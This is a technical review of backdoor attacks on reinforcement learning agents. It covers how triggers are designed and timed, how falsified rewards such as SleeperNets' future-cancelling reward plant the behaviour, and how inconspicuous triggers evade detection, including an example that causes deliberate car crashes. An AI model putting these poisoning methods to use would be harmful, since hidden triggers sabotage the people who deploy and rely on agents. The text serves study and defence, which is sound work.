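# Backdoor triggers in reinforcement learning agents: their design, duration and frequency, and the loss of return they cause

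## What a backdoored agent is and how its loss of return is measured

A backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and can later switch on with a chosen signal, the trigger. The agent does its task about as well as an ordinary one until the trigger appears in its observations, and then it acts badly and its score falls. Researchers have planted such backdoors in agents that play video games, control simulated walking robots and cars, and, more recently, control physical robots. How far the score falls depends partly on what the attacker makes the agent do, and partly on how long the trigger stays in view, how often it comes back, and when it arrives.

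### Agents, policies and return

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each discrete timestep, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward, that scores the step. Many researchers test backdoors on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its observation is a list of 11 numbers that give the positions, angles and velocities of its body parts, and its action is three torques applied at its joints. Under the default rules in Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, the robot earns one point for every timestep it stays upright, plus an amount for its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques.

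The loop of observation, action and reward repeats until the episode ends, because the robot has fallen or because time has run out. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Researchers usually set the discount factor γ slightly below 1 during training, so that later rewards count for less. For testing, they typically set it to 1, which makes the return the sum of all rewards in an episode. Because returns vary between episodes, *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the main experimental comparison of trigger timings, averages the return over 100 test episodes for each agent.

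The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation, so the same observation always produces the same probabilities. A recurrent policy also carries an internal state from one timestep to the next, so a trigger it observed fifty steps ago can still change what it does now. A memoryless policy keeps no trace of a trigger that has disappeared, although the actions it took while the trigger was present may have lasting effects, such as leaving the robot on the ground. Gong and colleagues tested only memoryless policies.

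Agents also differ in whether they train online or offline. An online agent learns by acting in the environment and observing the results. An offline agent learns without interacting with the environment, using a fixed dataset of observations, actions and rewards produced by some other policy, which suits tasks where trial and error is slow or dangerous. An attacker can backdoor an offline agent by altering a dataset and sharing it, as Gong and colleagues did. To backdoor an online agent, the attacker needs some control over the environment or the training process. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) gained that control by altering the simulator in which the victim trains.

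### The two conditions of a backdoor

Write x for an ordinary observation and f(x) for the same observation with the trigger added. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, a paper on defences, put the definition in two lines:

π_backdoored( · | x) ≈ π_clean( · | x)

π_backdoored( · | f(x)) ≈ π_target( · | f(x))

Each line compares two sets of action probabilities. The backdoored policy acts like a clean policy for the same task until the trigger appears, when it acts like a target policy the attacker chose.

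An attack that meets only one of the conditions is of little use. Rathbun and colleagues adapted an earlier attack, SleeperNets, to a task in which a wheeled robot must cross an intersection without hitting another robot. The backdoored agents took the attacker's action 99.8% of the time when the trigger was present, but without the trigger they averaged a return of 158.6, against 238.4 for agents trained without an attack. The standard deviation of the backdoored agents' return was 137.7, so some training runs probably went much worse than others. Anyone who tested such an agent before using it would have had reason to reject it.

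Papers differ on what it means for a backdoored agent to act like a clean policy. Yu and colleagues compare the two policies' actions, while the formal definition from Rathbun and colleagues compares only their expected returns. A backdoored robot that had learned a different gait of the same speed would pass the test on returns but fail the one on actions. In experiments, both Rathbun's group and Gong's use the benign return, which is the backdoored agent's episode return when no trigger is shown.

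### Targeted and untargeted backdoors

In a targeted backdoor, the attacker wants one fixed action whenever the trigger appears. For the simulated robots Hopper and Half-Cheetah, Rathbun and colleagues chose full torque in the negative direction at every joint, because it makes the robot fall over or stop moving. For the Atari game Breakout, they chose the action of doing nothing. In an untargeted backdoor, the attacker only wants a low return, so the bad action changes with the situation. Gong and colleagues built theirs by training a second agent to minimise its return and using that agent as the target policy. An agent that did this perfectly would run Half-Cheetah backwards, or steer a car out of its lane, as fast as possible.

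The usual measure for a targeted backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered timesteps at which the agent does what the attacker intended. Continuous actions can't be expected to match a target exactly, so Rathbun and colleagues count a success when every component of the action is within 0.2 of the target, for torques between −1 and 1. By this measure, their attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on the simulated robots. It succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on four Atari games, where the action must match exactly.

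The attack success rate measures how often the agent takes the attacker's target action when the trigger is present, not how much return it loses. Doing nothing for one frame of Breakout has no effect while the ball is flying away from the paddle, but may lose a life when the ball is about to land just beside it. A robot can often correct a single bad torque at the next timestep. Sometimes the target action is what a clean agent would have done anyway, as when the attacker's action is to accelerate and the intersection is empty. An agent could therefore have a success rate of 100% and lose almost no return, provided the trigger came rarely or at harmless moments. In their main comparisons on Half-Cheetah, Hopper and the Atari games, Rathbun and colleagues report the success rate and the benign return but no return under the trigger, so those results don't show how much harm a given schedule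 of triggers does. Yu and colleagues point out that rewards may look normal while a backdoor is active, in which case a defender who watches only rewards will miss it.

With an untargeted backdoor there is no single action to count, and Gong and colleagues judge success by the fall in return itself.

### Trigger length, trigger interval, exposure and effect duration

Papers on trigger timing often conflate four quantities. Trigger length is the number of consecutive timesteps the trigger stays present. Trigger interval is the number of timesteps from one brief appearance of the trigger to the next. Exposure is the total number of timesteps in an episode at which the trigger is present, whether or not they are consecutive. Effect duration is the number of timesteps the bad behaviour lasts once it starts, whether or not the trigger is still present.

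A single-frame trigger lasts one timestep and may appear many times in an episode. A persistent trigger lasts several timesteps without a break. Gong and colleagues call a regular series of single-frame triggers "distributed" and a single unbroken run "one-time". In an episode of 1,000 timesteps, a single-frame trigger at an interval of 50 appears 1,000 / 50 = 20 times. This series and one persistent trigger with a length of 20 both have an exposure of 20, or 2% of the episode. However, the agent has 49 ordinary observations in which to recover after each single-frame trigger, and none during the persistent trigger.

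The attacker does not fully control exposure because it also depends on the episode's length. If the robot falls at step 300 and this ends the episode, a trigger set to appear every 50 steps will have appeared about six times instead of twenty. A trigger shown for 20 consecutive steps from step 100 would already have finished.

The length of a timestep also varies between environments. Under the default settings, one timestep covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time in Hopper and 0.05 seconds in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*. A 20-step trigger therefore lasts 0.16 seconds in Hopper and one second in Half Cheetah, and probably affects the two robots differently.

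Researchers use "persistent" both for a trigger that stays and for an effect that stays. Yu and colleagues, for example, use "persistent target actions" to refer to behaviour. Here, "persistent" describes only the trigger, and an effect that outlives its trigger is called a lasting effect. With a memoryless policy, the trigger and its effect last for nearly the same time, because the policy stops choosing the attacker's actions once the trigger is gone, even if the trouble those actions caused continues. A recurrent policy can keep misbehaving long after a single-frame trigger.

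Yu and colleagues also distinguish "instant" from "sequential" triggers. A sequential trigger is a pattern spread over several timesteps, such as four particular actions in a row by an opponent, and no single step is enough to activate the backdoor. It is easy to confuse with a persistent trigger of the kind Gong and colleagues use, which repeats one complete signal, so any of its timesteps could activate the backdoor alone.

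### The benchmarks and how their episodes end

Most of the evidence on timing comes from a few simulated tasks. Hopper, Walker2D and Half-Cheetah run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and reward a robot for moving forward in a flat, two-dimensional world. Hopper has one leg, Walker2D adds a second, and Half-Cheetah runs on a front leg and a back leg. In the lane-keeping task in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the agent receives a small camera image of the road and has to stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles.

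Whether failure ends the episode strongly affects the return. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* uses "termination" for an episode that stops because the agent has reached an end state, such as a fall, and "truncation" for one stopped by a time limit. The three robot tasks have a default limit of 1,000 timesteps, but only some of them can end sooner.

| Benchmark | Observation | Action | Early end on failure |
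|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3 torques | Yes, if the torso sinks to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) |
| Walker2D | 17 numbers | 6 torques | Yes, if the torso leaves the range of heights from 0.8 to 2.0 or tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) |
| Half-Cheetah | 17 numbers | 6 torques | No |
| CARLA lane keeping | 48 × 48 colour image | 2 controls | Yes, on collision |

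The Walker2D limits are the defaults in Gymnasium's *Walker2D*. A Hopper that falls at step 100 loses all the reward it would have earned in the remaining 900 steps, including 900 points for staying upright. A good Hopper agent earns only about 3,500 points in total. A Half-Cheetah that stumbles at step 100 loses reward only until it is running again. The same few bad actions can therefore reduce the return by very different amounts in the two tasks.

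Gong and colleagues state that episodes in all three robot tasks last 1,000 timesteps. That matches the default rules for Half-Cheetah, but Hopper and Walker2D episodes can end early by default, according to the documentation of both Gymnasium and its predecessor, Gym. An experimenter can switch this rule off. Unless Gong and colleagues did so, 1,000 timesteps is the maximum length of a Hopper or Walker2D episode, and many triggered episodes were probably shorter.

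Gong and colleagues write that a collision in the lane-keeping task brings a negative reward and ends the episode. Their clean agents' episodes averaged 200.2 timesteps. CARLA supplies only the simulated world, and whoever builds a task on it decides the reward and what ends an episode, so two results "on CARLA" may not be comparable.

Other experiments use highway driving, in which a car must keep up its speed and change lanes in traffic, and a crash normally ends the episode. In Atari games, the agent sees the screen image and chooses from a short list of joystick moves. An episode usually lasts until the player has no lives left, though experimenters often change this, for example by treating each lost life as the end of an episode. Scores vary widely between games. The untampered agents that Rathbun and colleagues trained averaged 17,322 on Q*bert and 380 on Frogger.

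### Turning a fall in return into a percentage

A loss of 500 points would be nearly everything a good agent has to lose in the lane-keeping task, and about a tenth of it in Half-Cheetah. Researchers therefore rescale returns before comparing them. *D4RL* (2020), the collection from which Gong and colleagues took their datasets, sets the average return of an agent that acts at random to 0 and that of an expert to 100. Gong and colleagues keep the form of this calculation and change its end points. Their zero is the weakest agent they could train, one that tries to fail, and their maximum is the best clean agent:

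normalised return = (return − weakest) / (best − weakest)

They then express the effect of the trigger as a relative change, in which both returns are normalised:

relative change = 100% × (return under trigger − benign return) / benign return

In Half-Cheetah, the weakest agent scored −374 and the best 4,706, and returns are normalised so that these scores become 0 and 1. One backdoored agent had a benign return of 4,555, or 0.970 after normalising. Under a 20-step trigger, its return fell to 1,924, or 0.452. The relative change in normalised return is −53.4%, where a negative value means a drop.

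Some of any such drop may come from the altered observation itself, which could confuse even an agent with no backdoor. Gong and colleagues controlled for this by showing the same trigger to clean agents.

Put one formula into the other and the best agent cancels out. In raw returns, what remains is

relative change = 100% × (return under trigger − benign return) / (benign return − weakest)

The percentage is the share of its own lead over the weakest agent that the backdoored agent loses. This is a sensible measure if the agent has learned its task. If it hasn't, the lead is tiny, and the percentage can be misleadingly large or even have the wrong sign. Gong and colleagues trained one Half-Cheetah agent with an algorithm that failed on that dataset. Its benign return was −300, only 74 points above the weakest agent's, and under the 20-step trigger it scored −325. The loss of 25 points counts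 as a drop of 33.8% (25 / 74), although it is half a percent of the distance between the weakest agent and the best, and the robot could not run even without the trigger. If the weakest agent had scored −290, the same loss would have appeared as a gain of 250%.

Such cases also affect the average drop that Gong and colleagues report for each task, which is the mean of the percentage drops across nine training algorithms. An agent that learned nothing therefore counts as much as one that learned the task well. In lane keeping, where the best clean agent scored 440, five of the nine backdoored agents had a benign return below 50.

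## What the trigger looks like within a single observation

An attacker designing a trigger chooses which pixels or sensor readings to change and what values to give them. The altered observation may be one that could never occur without tampering, such as a game screen with a coloured square in the corner, or one that ordinary operation might produce. These choices affect how reliably the agent learns the backdoor and how easily a defender could notice the trigger.

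### Patches and altered sensor readings

For an agent that sees images, the usual trigger is a small patch. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, an early attack on Atari agents, compute each pixel of the triggered image as

new pixel = (1 − λ) × old pixel + λ × patch pixel

The mask λ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the patch replaces what was there. Kiourti and colleagues used a 3 × 3 square in the upper-left corner, in a shade that stands out from the background. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together, at 84 × 84 pixels each, and the patch altered only the newest frame, covering about 0.1% of it. An attacker who could only draw on the game screen would get a longer trigger than intended, because a patch that appears for one frame stays in the agent's observation for three more frames.

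If the agent receives a list of numbers, the attacker overwrites one or more of them. Gong's group used a changed velocity reading as the trigger for the simulated robots and an image patch for lane keeping.

A trigger can also change the whole observation. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, trained one agent to play the Atari game Boxing from the contents of the console's memory. Their trigger multiplied every number in memory by 10 and kept the remainder after division by 255, so that 30 became 45. A second agent played from screen images, and its trigger was a grey top-left corner. Both agents trained with the reward reversed whenever the trigger was present. They averaged 52 points without the trigger but lost heavily with it, averaging −66 and −60.

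*PNAct* (2025) points out that an attacker can activate a backdoor by altering the agent's input or by changing the environment. A coloured patch could be added either way, as a digital edit or a piece of paper, but scrambling a console's memory requires access to the data on its way to the agent.

### Triggers that can occur naturally

Ashcraft and Karra distinguish simple triggers, which are patterns in observations that the environment cannot produce, from in-distribution triggers, which are patterns in observations that it can produce. Suppose an agent plays Breakout from a list that gives the ball's speed, direction and position and the paddle's position. A particular combination of ball speed, direction and position would be an in-distribution trigger, because it can occur in normal play.

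The test environment was a grid world where the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the grid, which also has an extra line of three lava squares. When the extra line meets the river to form a cross or a T, the backdoored agent is meant to walk into the lava. In 100 test episodes without this pattern, the agent reached the goal 97 times. In 100 episodes where it saw the pattern, the agent walked into the pattern 94 times. The attacker only has to choose the layout, without tampering with the agent's observations.

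A natural trigger makes the two conditions of a backdoor conflict, because some ordinary observations also contain the trigger. The attacker has to give up normal behaviour in those observations, and how much is lost depends on how often the pattern appears by chance. If it appears once in every 1,000 ordinary timesteps, an episode of 1,000 timesteps will contain about one accidental activation.

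Ashcraft and Karra's other example is a game in which several pursuers have to surround a moving target. They trained one pursuer to stop one step short of surrounding it, so the trigger is an observation in which the target is almost surrounded. Every successful capture has to pass through that position. It is therefore unclear how this agent could still do its normal task, and they report no score for it.

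Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, chose a natural trigger that an attacker can create by driving. They simulated 21 vehicles on a circular road 230 metres long, where human drivers tend to produce waves of braking and accelerating. A reinforcement learning agent controls one car and learns to smooth out these waves. It observes the position and speed of its own car and of the car in front, which the attacker drives.

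In the version they call the insurance attack, the attacker wants to be hit from behind, because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. The trigger is a narrow range of situations centred on these values:

- the victim's car travels at 4.02 metres per second
- the attacker's car travels at 1.99 metres per second
- the gap between them is 2.36 metres

A clean agent brakes in this situation, while the backdoored agent accelerates. Wang and colleagues started the simulation from 20 random arrangements of traffic, and the attack caused a crash every time. Without the trigger, the backdoored agent earned an average return of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean agent.

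A second attack uses two triggers to bring the traffic waves back. In a demonstration, the first trigger made the car brake hard, and the second made it accelerate five seconds later. The waves had formed again about 20 seconds after that.

To keep the triggers inconspicuous, Wang and colleagues first ruled out physically impossible speeds and gaps. They then measured how unusual each remaining candidate was with the Mahalanobis distance:

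d(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here x is the candidate, m is the average of the normal traffic data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and which ones vary together. A high speed and a short gap may each be common but rarely occur together, and the measure accounts for this. Ninety-nine percent of the normal data scored below 26.98. The crash trigger scored 8.8 and one of the congestion triggers scored 15.48, so both passed. The test is lenient, though, because a situation rarer than 95% of normal traffic could still pass. Two standard detection methods, which look for poisoned samples that stand out inside the network, also failed to distinguish the triggers from normal data.

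*StepTrigger* (2026) used a legged robot's contact state as the trigger, although a vision-language model guides the robots in that attack.

### Choosing the sensor reading and its value

Attackers who overwrite sensor readings have mostly picked the reading and its value by hand or at random. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, tested how much this matters by varying both. The attack success rate and the normal performance of the agents fluctuated widely, and some combinations failed completely. Li and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, their harmonic mean:

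combined score = 2 × success × normal performance / (success + normal performance)

Normal performance is the benign return scaled from 0 to 1, and the combined score is low if either part is low. In Hopper and BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground, putting the trigger on a poorly chosen reading could bring the combined score below 0.2.

Their own method starts from an agent whose normal performance has levelled off. It looks for the reading with the most influence on the agent's actions, which it measures with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the sensor readings, and the winnings are the policy's output, such as a torque. The Shapley value of reading j is

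φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] × [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of readings that leaves out j, |S| is the number of readings in S, and D is the total number of readings. f(S) is the policy's output when the readings in S have their actual values and all others have their average values. The second bracket is the change in output when j moves from its average to its actual value. The weights make φⱼ the average of this change over all possible orders of switching the readings to their actual values.

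Take a robot with only two readings, tilt and speed. Suppose the torque is 0 when both are at their averages, 0.6 when only the tilt has its actual value, 0.1 when only the speed does, and 0.9 when both do. With two readings, each weight is ½:

φ(tilt) = ½ × (0.6 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7

φ(speed) = ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.2

The two values add up to 0.9, the whole change in torque. Tilt has more influence, so it is the better place for a trigger.

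An exact calculation needs the policy's output for every set of readings. For 17 readings, that is 2¹⁷ = 131,072 outputs for a single observation. Li and colleagues instead sample between 100 and 10,000 sets per observation and fit a weighted linear model to the outputs, a standard approximation called SHAP. They repeat this for many observations, average the absolute values of φⱼ, and choose the reading with the highest average. Without absolute values, a reading that raises the torque in some situations and lowers it in others could appear to have no influence.

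To set the value, they take a typical observation s, replace the chosen reading with a candidate v, and search for the v that brings the policy's average action μ closest to the attacker's target:

v* = the v that minimises ‖μ(s with the reading set to v) − target action‖²

If the agent chooses from a list of actions, Li and colleagues maximise the probability of the target action instead. The search starts in the middle of the reading's valid range and follows the gradient without leaving that range. It needs gradients through the agent's network, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the attacker doesn't know the network's structure.

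Because the search runs on a policy that hasn't yet learned the backdoor, it finds a value that already pushes a clean agent towards the bad action. This probably makes the backdoor easier to learn, but it also makes it harder to distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness to altered inputs. Kiourti and colleagues require a clean agent to perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Li and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test clean agents with the trigger, so it can't show how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor.

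That comparison covers nine tasks and five earlier methods. TrojDRL and UNIDOOR use fixed triggers, and BadRL tunes its triggers and concentrates on selected states. TW-DRL uses a similar mechanism to watermark agents, and the last method is Ashcraft and Karra's. These are the results on two robots for agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm:

| Method | Hopper: normal performance | Hopper: attack success | Half-Cheetah: normal performance | Half-Cheetah: attack success |
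|---|---|---|---|---|
| TooBadRL | 94% | 98% | 82% | 89% |
| TrojDRL | 61% | 99% | 60% | 87% |
| BadRL | 98% | 74% | 98% | 70% |
| UNIDOOR | 79% | 61% | 82% | 90% |
| TW-DRL | 47% | 89% | 40% | 87% |
| In-distribution | 94% | 2% | 90% | 1% |

On Hopper, TrojDRL's trigger succeeds as often as TooBadRL's optimised trigger but leaves the agent much worse at its normal task. On Half-Cheetah, UNIDOOR uses a simple threshold and does as well as TooBadRL. Averaged over three training algorithms, TooBadRL has the highest combined score in all nine tasks, but its lead over the next best method is large only on Hopper (0.82 against 0.62) and is below 0.04 in the other eight.

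Some of these figures are doubtful, which matters when the margins are so small. For PPO agents in Reacher, a robot-arm task, the published combined score is 0.910, but the published success rate and normal performance combine to 0.890. Averaging over training runs can't explain the difference, because it could only make the published score lower than 0.890.

The methods also differ in how they reward bad actions, so a better test of trigger design is to change only the trigger's value within TooBadRL. On Hopper, the optimised value had a combined score of 0.98, compared with 0.73 for the midpoint of the observed values, 0.70 for the median, 0.51 for the mean, 0.43 for the minimum, 0.41 for the maximum and 0.16 for a random value. Optimisation also produced clear gains on the other three tasks in this test.

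Changing more readings brought little benefit. When the trigger covered every reading in BipedalWalker instead of only the most influential one, attack success rose from 98.1% to 99.7% and normal performance fell from 97.9% to 92.9%.

The precision of the trigger value matters more. Adding random noise of up to 0.05 to the value during the search lowered the combined score from at least 0.97 to about 0.85 in all four tasks, and noise of up to 0.10 lowered it to around 0.2 or less in several. Li and colleagues take this as a guide to how the attack would cope with noisy sensors, but it's only indirect evidence because they added the noise while choosing the trigger, not to the readings of a finished agent.

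### Triggers for a robot with several sensors

On a physical robot, an attacker may control only part of the observation. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, attacked a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy receives an 84 × 84 camera image and 36 distances to surrounding objects, measured by a laser sensor called a LiDAR. The attacker can put a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see, but can't control the LiDAR readings, which depend on where the robot is.

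The policy combines both inputs before it chooses an action, so a patch beside a wall and the same patch in open space are different observations. A policy that has learned to turn right at one may not do so at the other. The same problem exists in Atari, where everything outside the patch also varies. On the robot, though, a LiDAR reading of a nearby wall may push the policy strongly towards one action, and the patch has to outweigh it.

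DGBA, an attack by Huang and colleagues, trains the agent on many different patches instead of one. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, generates patches to suit the current camera image. The training program also varies each patch's size, brightness and contrast, and sometimes covers part of it, to imitate what a real camera might see. The patch takes up 16 × 16 pixels near the bottom of the image, or 3.6% of it, and the attack leaves the LiDAR readings unchanged. For the test, Huang and colleagues printed a generated patch and placed it on the robot's route. The target behaviour was to turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop.

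They compared DGBA with three earlier attacks, all of which altered 5% of the training timesteps. The tests used two training algorithms, PPO and TRPO:

| Attack | PPO: reaches goal without trigger | PPO: target behaviour with trigger | TRPO: reaches goal without trigger | TRPO: target behaviour with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
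| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

DGBA's success rate with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when a single fixed patch replaced the generated ones, and to 56.7% without the variations in size and lighting. Altering randomly chosen training timesteps had a similar effect, reducing success to 51.6%.

Variety in training clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. Huang and colleagues argue that varied patches make the backdoor less sensitive to changes in the LiDAR readings. But an agent trained on one fixed patch also sees it alongside many different LiDAR readings, and in their mathematical argument they assert the advantage without proving it. Another explanation is that varied patches prepare the agent for differences in how a printed patch looks to the camera. One could test the two explanations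 separately by keeping the view of the patch constant while moving the obstacles, then varying the view while keeping the obstacles still. The evidence is also limited to one robot and one navigation task, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Distinctive and inconspicuous triggers

A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs unless it is trained to do otherwise. An agent can therefore learn a distinctive trigger, such as a bright patch that never occurs in the game, with little effect on its normal behaviour. An inconspicuous trigger resembles observations that call for normal behaviour, so the agent has to learn to respond very differently to similar inputs. When it confuses them, it either misses the trigger or activates the backdoor when no trigger is present.

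The low success of in-distribution triggers in Li and colleagues' robot tasks fits this account, as those agents learned the normal task well and almost ignored the trigger. But Ashcraft and Karra never tried their method on these robots, and in the same comparison it succeeded 96% of the time on CartPole, a much simpler balancing task. A natural trigger can also be very reliable, as Wang and colleagues' caused 20 crashes in 20 attempts. Their agent observed only a few numbers, and they chose the trigger carefully, which may explain the difference.

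When Li and colleagues tried different trigger values on Hopper, the highest and lowest observed values did worse than the median, even though the extremes should be the most distinctive. The agent may already react strongly to extreme readings, for example by trying to catch a fall, and the backdoor would then have to override that reaction. The score combines performance on the attack and the normal task, so it doesn't show which suffered.

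How noticeable a trigger is also depends on the observer. Anyone in the room can see a patch on the floor, though they may not find it suspicious. A person watching a robot won't notice a false reading of its torso angle, but a program that compares consecutive observations might. TooBadRL keeps each reading within its valid range, so a triggered observation could look normal by itself. But if the trigger lasts one timestep in Hopper, the torso appears to jump to a new angle and back within 0.016 seconds, which may be physically impossible. A persistent trigger produces only two such jumps, at its start and its end, while 20 separate one-timestep triggers produce 40.

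Ashcraft and Karra expected natural triggers to be harder to detect because detection methods usually look for anomalies, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues' results support it for the two detection methods they tried.

### How the design of one frame affects the loss of return

The design of the trigger mainly determines the attack success rate. If the trigger is shown for 20 timesteps, a success rate of 98% results in about 20 bad actions, and a rate of 74% in about 15. A better trigger should therefore cause a larger drop in return, all else being equal. Once an agent has learned the backdoor, however, the trigger's appearance may hardly matter. In Boxing, scrambling the whole memory and greying out one corner led to scores only six points apart.

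Neither Li's group nor Huang's reports the return under the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues measure the loss of performance, but with the trigger present at almost every timestep, so we can't tell from their results what effect a short or occasional trigger would have. They also define time to failure, the number of consecutive triggered timesteps before the agent loses a life, which comes closer to measuring how long a trigger has to last.

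Some triggers can occur only in certain situations, which largely determines their timing. Wang and colleagues' crash trigger can occur only when the victim is already close behind a slower car. In one test, the victim was travelling at 3.99 metres per second, 2.17 metres behind the attacker's car, which was travelling at 2.23 metres per second. Even at a constant speed, the victim would have hit the attacker's car in about 1.2 seconds. Because it accelerated, it crashed after one second. Most of the harm came from the failure to brake. On a two-lane road, the backdoored car accelerated at only 0.09 metres per second squared, far below the intended 0.69, and still crashed one second later. Once active, the crash trigger remains active until the impact because the gap only shrinks.

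When the trigger is a patch on the floor, the target behaviour affects how long the trigger lasts. A robot that turns away soon loses sight of the patch and should then return to normal, since Huang and colleagues' policy is memoryless, but one that stops in front of the patch keeps it in view and may stay there until the episode ends. Under their training reward, driving straight ahead at full speed in open space earns 0.22 points per timestep and standing still earns 0.02. Stopping for 10 timesteps would therefore reduce the return by 2 points, and stopping from timestep 100 to the limit of 500 would reduce it by 80.

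## How training ties the trigger to bad behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to repeat actions that appear to lead to a high return. To plant a backdoor, an attacker arranges the training so that the bad action appears to lead to a higher return than any other when the trigger is present, and changes as little as possible when it is absent. Early attackers did this by falsifying rewards, while later ones left the rewards alone or added the backdoor after training.

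### Fixed rewards

The TrojDRL attack by Kiourti and colleagues intercepts what passes between the game and the agent. At regular intervals during training, it adds the patch to an observation and replaces the reward for that timestep:

false reward = +1 if the agent takes the target action, −1 if it takes any other

Ordinary rewards in their experiments also lie between −1 and 1, so no false reward is out of range.

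The penalty is necessary because of how the agent learns. Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the return the agent can expect from observation s onwards. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a. If every action earned +1 under the trigger, then, leaving aside later rewards, the critic would learn that V is 1 and every action would have an advantage of 0, so training would not favour the target action. If instead the target action earns +1 and the others −1, and the agent takes the target action half the time, V is 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others have −1.

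A strong attacker, such as a company paid to train the agent, can also replace the agent's actions. Kiourti and colleagues then force the target action on half of the triggered timesteps and a different action on the other half, so the agent receives both rewards equally often. A weak attacker controls only the environment and has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own. For an untargeted backdoor, the attack replaces the agent's action with a random one and always gives a reward of +1, which teaches the agent to act at random.

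The targeted attack needed to alter only 20,000 of 80 million observations (0.025%), fewer than the untargeted attack. The backdoored agents played badly when the trigger was present and otherwise as well as clean agents.

### Why a fixed reward can fail

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved in *SleeperNets* (2024) that no false reward of fixed size works in every environment. An agent weighs the immediate reward against all the reward it expects later, so a fixed false reward may be too small to change which action it chooses.

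Consider an agent at a junction with two actions. If it stops, the episode ends and it earns nothing. If it goes, it earns nothing at once but 1 point at every timestep from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the road ahead is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 points from the next timestep, or 0.9 × 10 = 9 points from the junction. The attacker wants the agent to stop when it sees the trigger, and uses TrojDRL's rewards:

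stop: 1 + 0 = 1

go: −1 + 9 = 8

The agent goes anyway, so the attack fails. A false reward of ±5 would work here, since stopping would be worth 5 and going only 4. But if the agent received 10 points per timestep on the road, the attacker would need a false reward of more than ±45.

Large false rewards cause a different problem, because an agent that earns a bonus whenever the trigger appears has a reason to stay where it might appear. In a second example from Rathbun and colleagues, the agent can reach the finish by a fast or a slow route, and the slow route gives it one more chance of a bonus. If the bonus equals the reward for finishing, as the example assumes, the agent learns to take the slow route when the discount factor γ is greater than 1 − β, where β is the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, γ must be above 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 many researchers use. At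 the same poisoning rate and γ = 0.99, the agent learns to take the slow route if the bonus is more than twice the reward for finishing.

### Rewards that depend on the future

SleeperNets solves both problems by subtracting the future from the false reward. If the trigger is present and the next observation is s′, the reward becomes

r′ = 1[target action] − γV(s′)

where 1[target action] is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term cancels everything the agent will earn afterwards. At the junction:

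stop: (1 − 0) + 0 = 1

go: (0 − 9) + 9 = 0

Stopping now wins by 1 point, however much the road pays.

The attacker also has to correct the reward just before the trigger. The junction is normally worth 9 points, but with the trigger present it is worth only 1, so the agent might learn to avoid junctions. Writing f(s′) for the next observation with the trigger added, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − γV(f(s′)) + γV(s′)

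In the example, this adds −0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.2 points, exactly the amount the trigger removed. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with both changes, a policy that maximises its return always takes the target action under the trigger and otherwise behaves optimally for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally.

In practice, the attacker doesn't know V. SleeperNets waits until an episode has finished, picks timesteps at random, adds the trigger to their observations, and estimates V from the rewards the agent collected after each one. This requires access to the finished episodes before the agent learns from them. SleeperNets also replaces the 1 and 0 with +c and −c, and multiplies the term for future rewards by an adjustable weight.

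Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL and with BadRL, which concentrates on moments when the target action would do most harm. All three used the same hand-made triggers, such as a checkerboard on the screen. In the results below, benign return is a percentage of an untampered agent's return, capped at 100%:

| Environment | SleeperNets: success | SleeperNets: benign return | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: benign return | BadRL: success | BadRL: benign return |
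|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% | 96.5% | 86.7% | 81.3% | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 38.8% | 100% |
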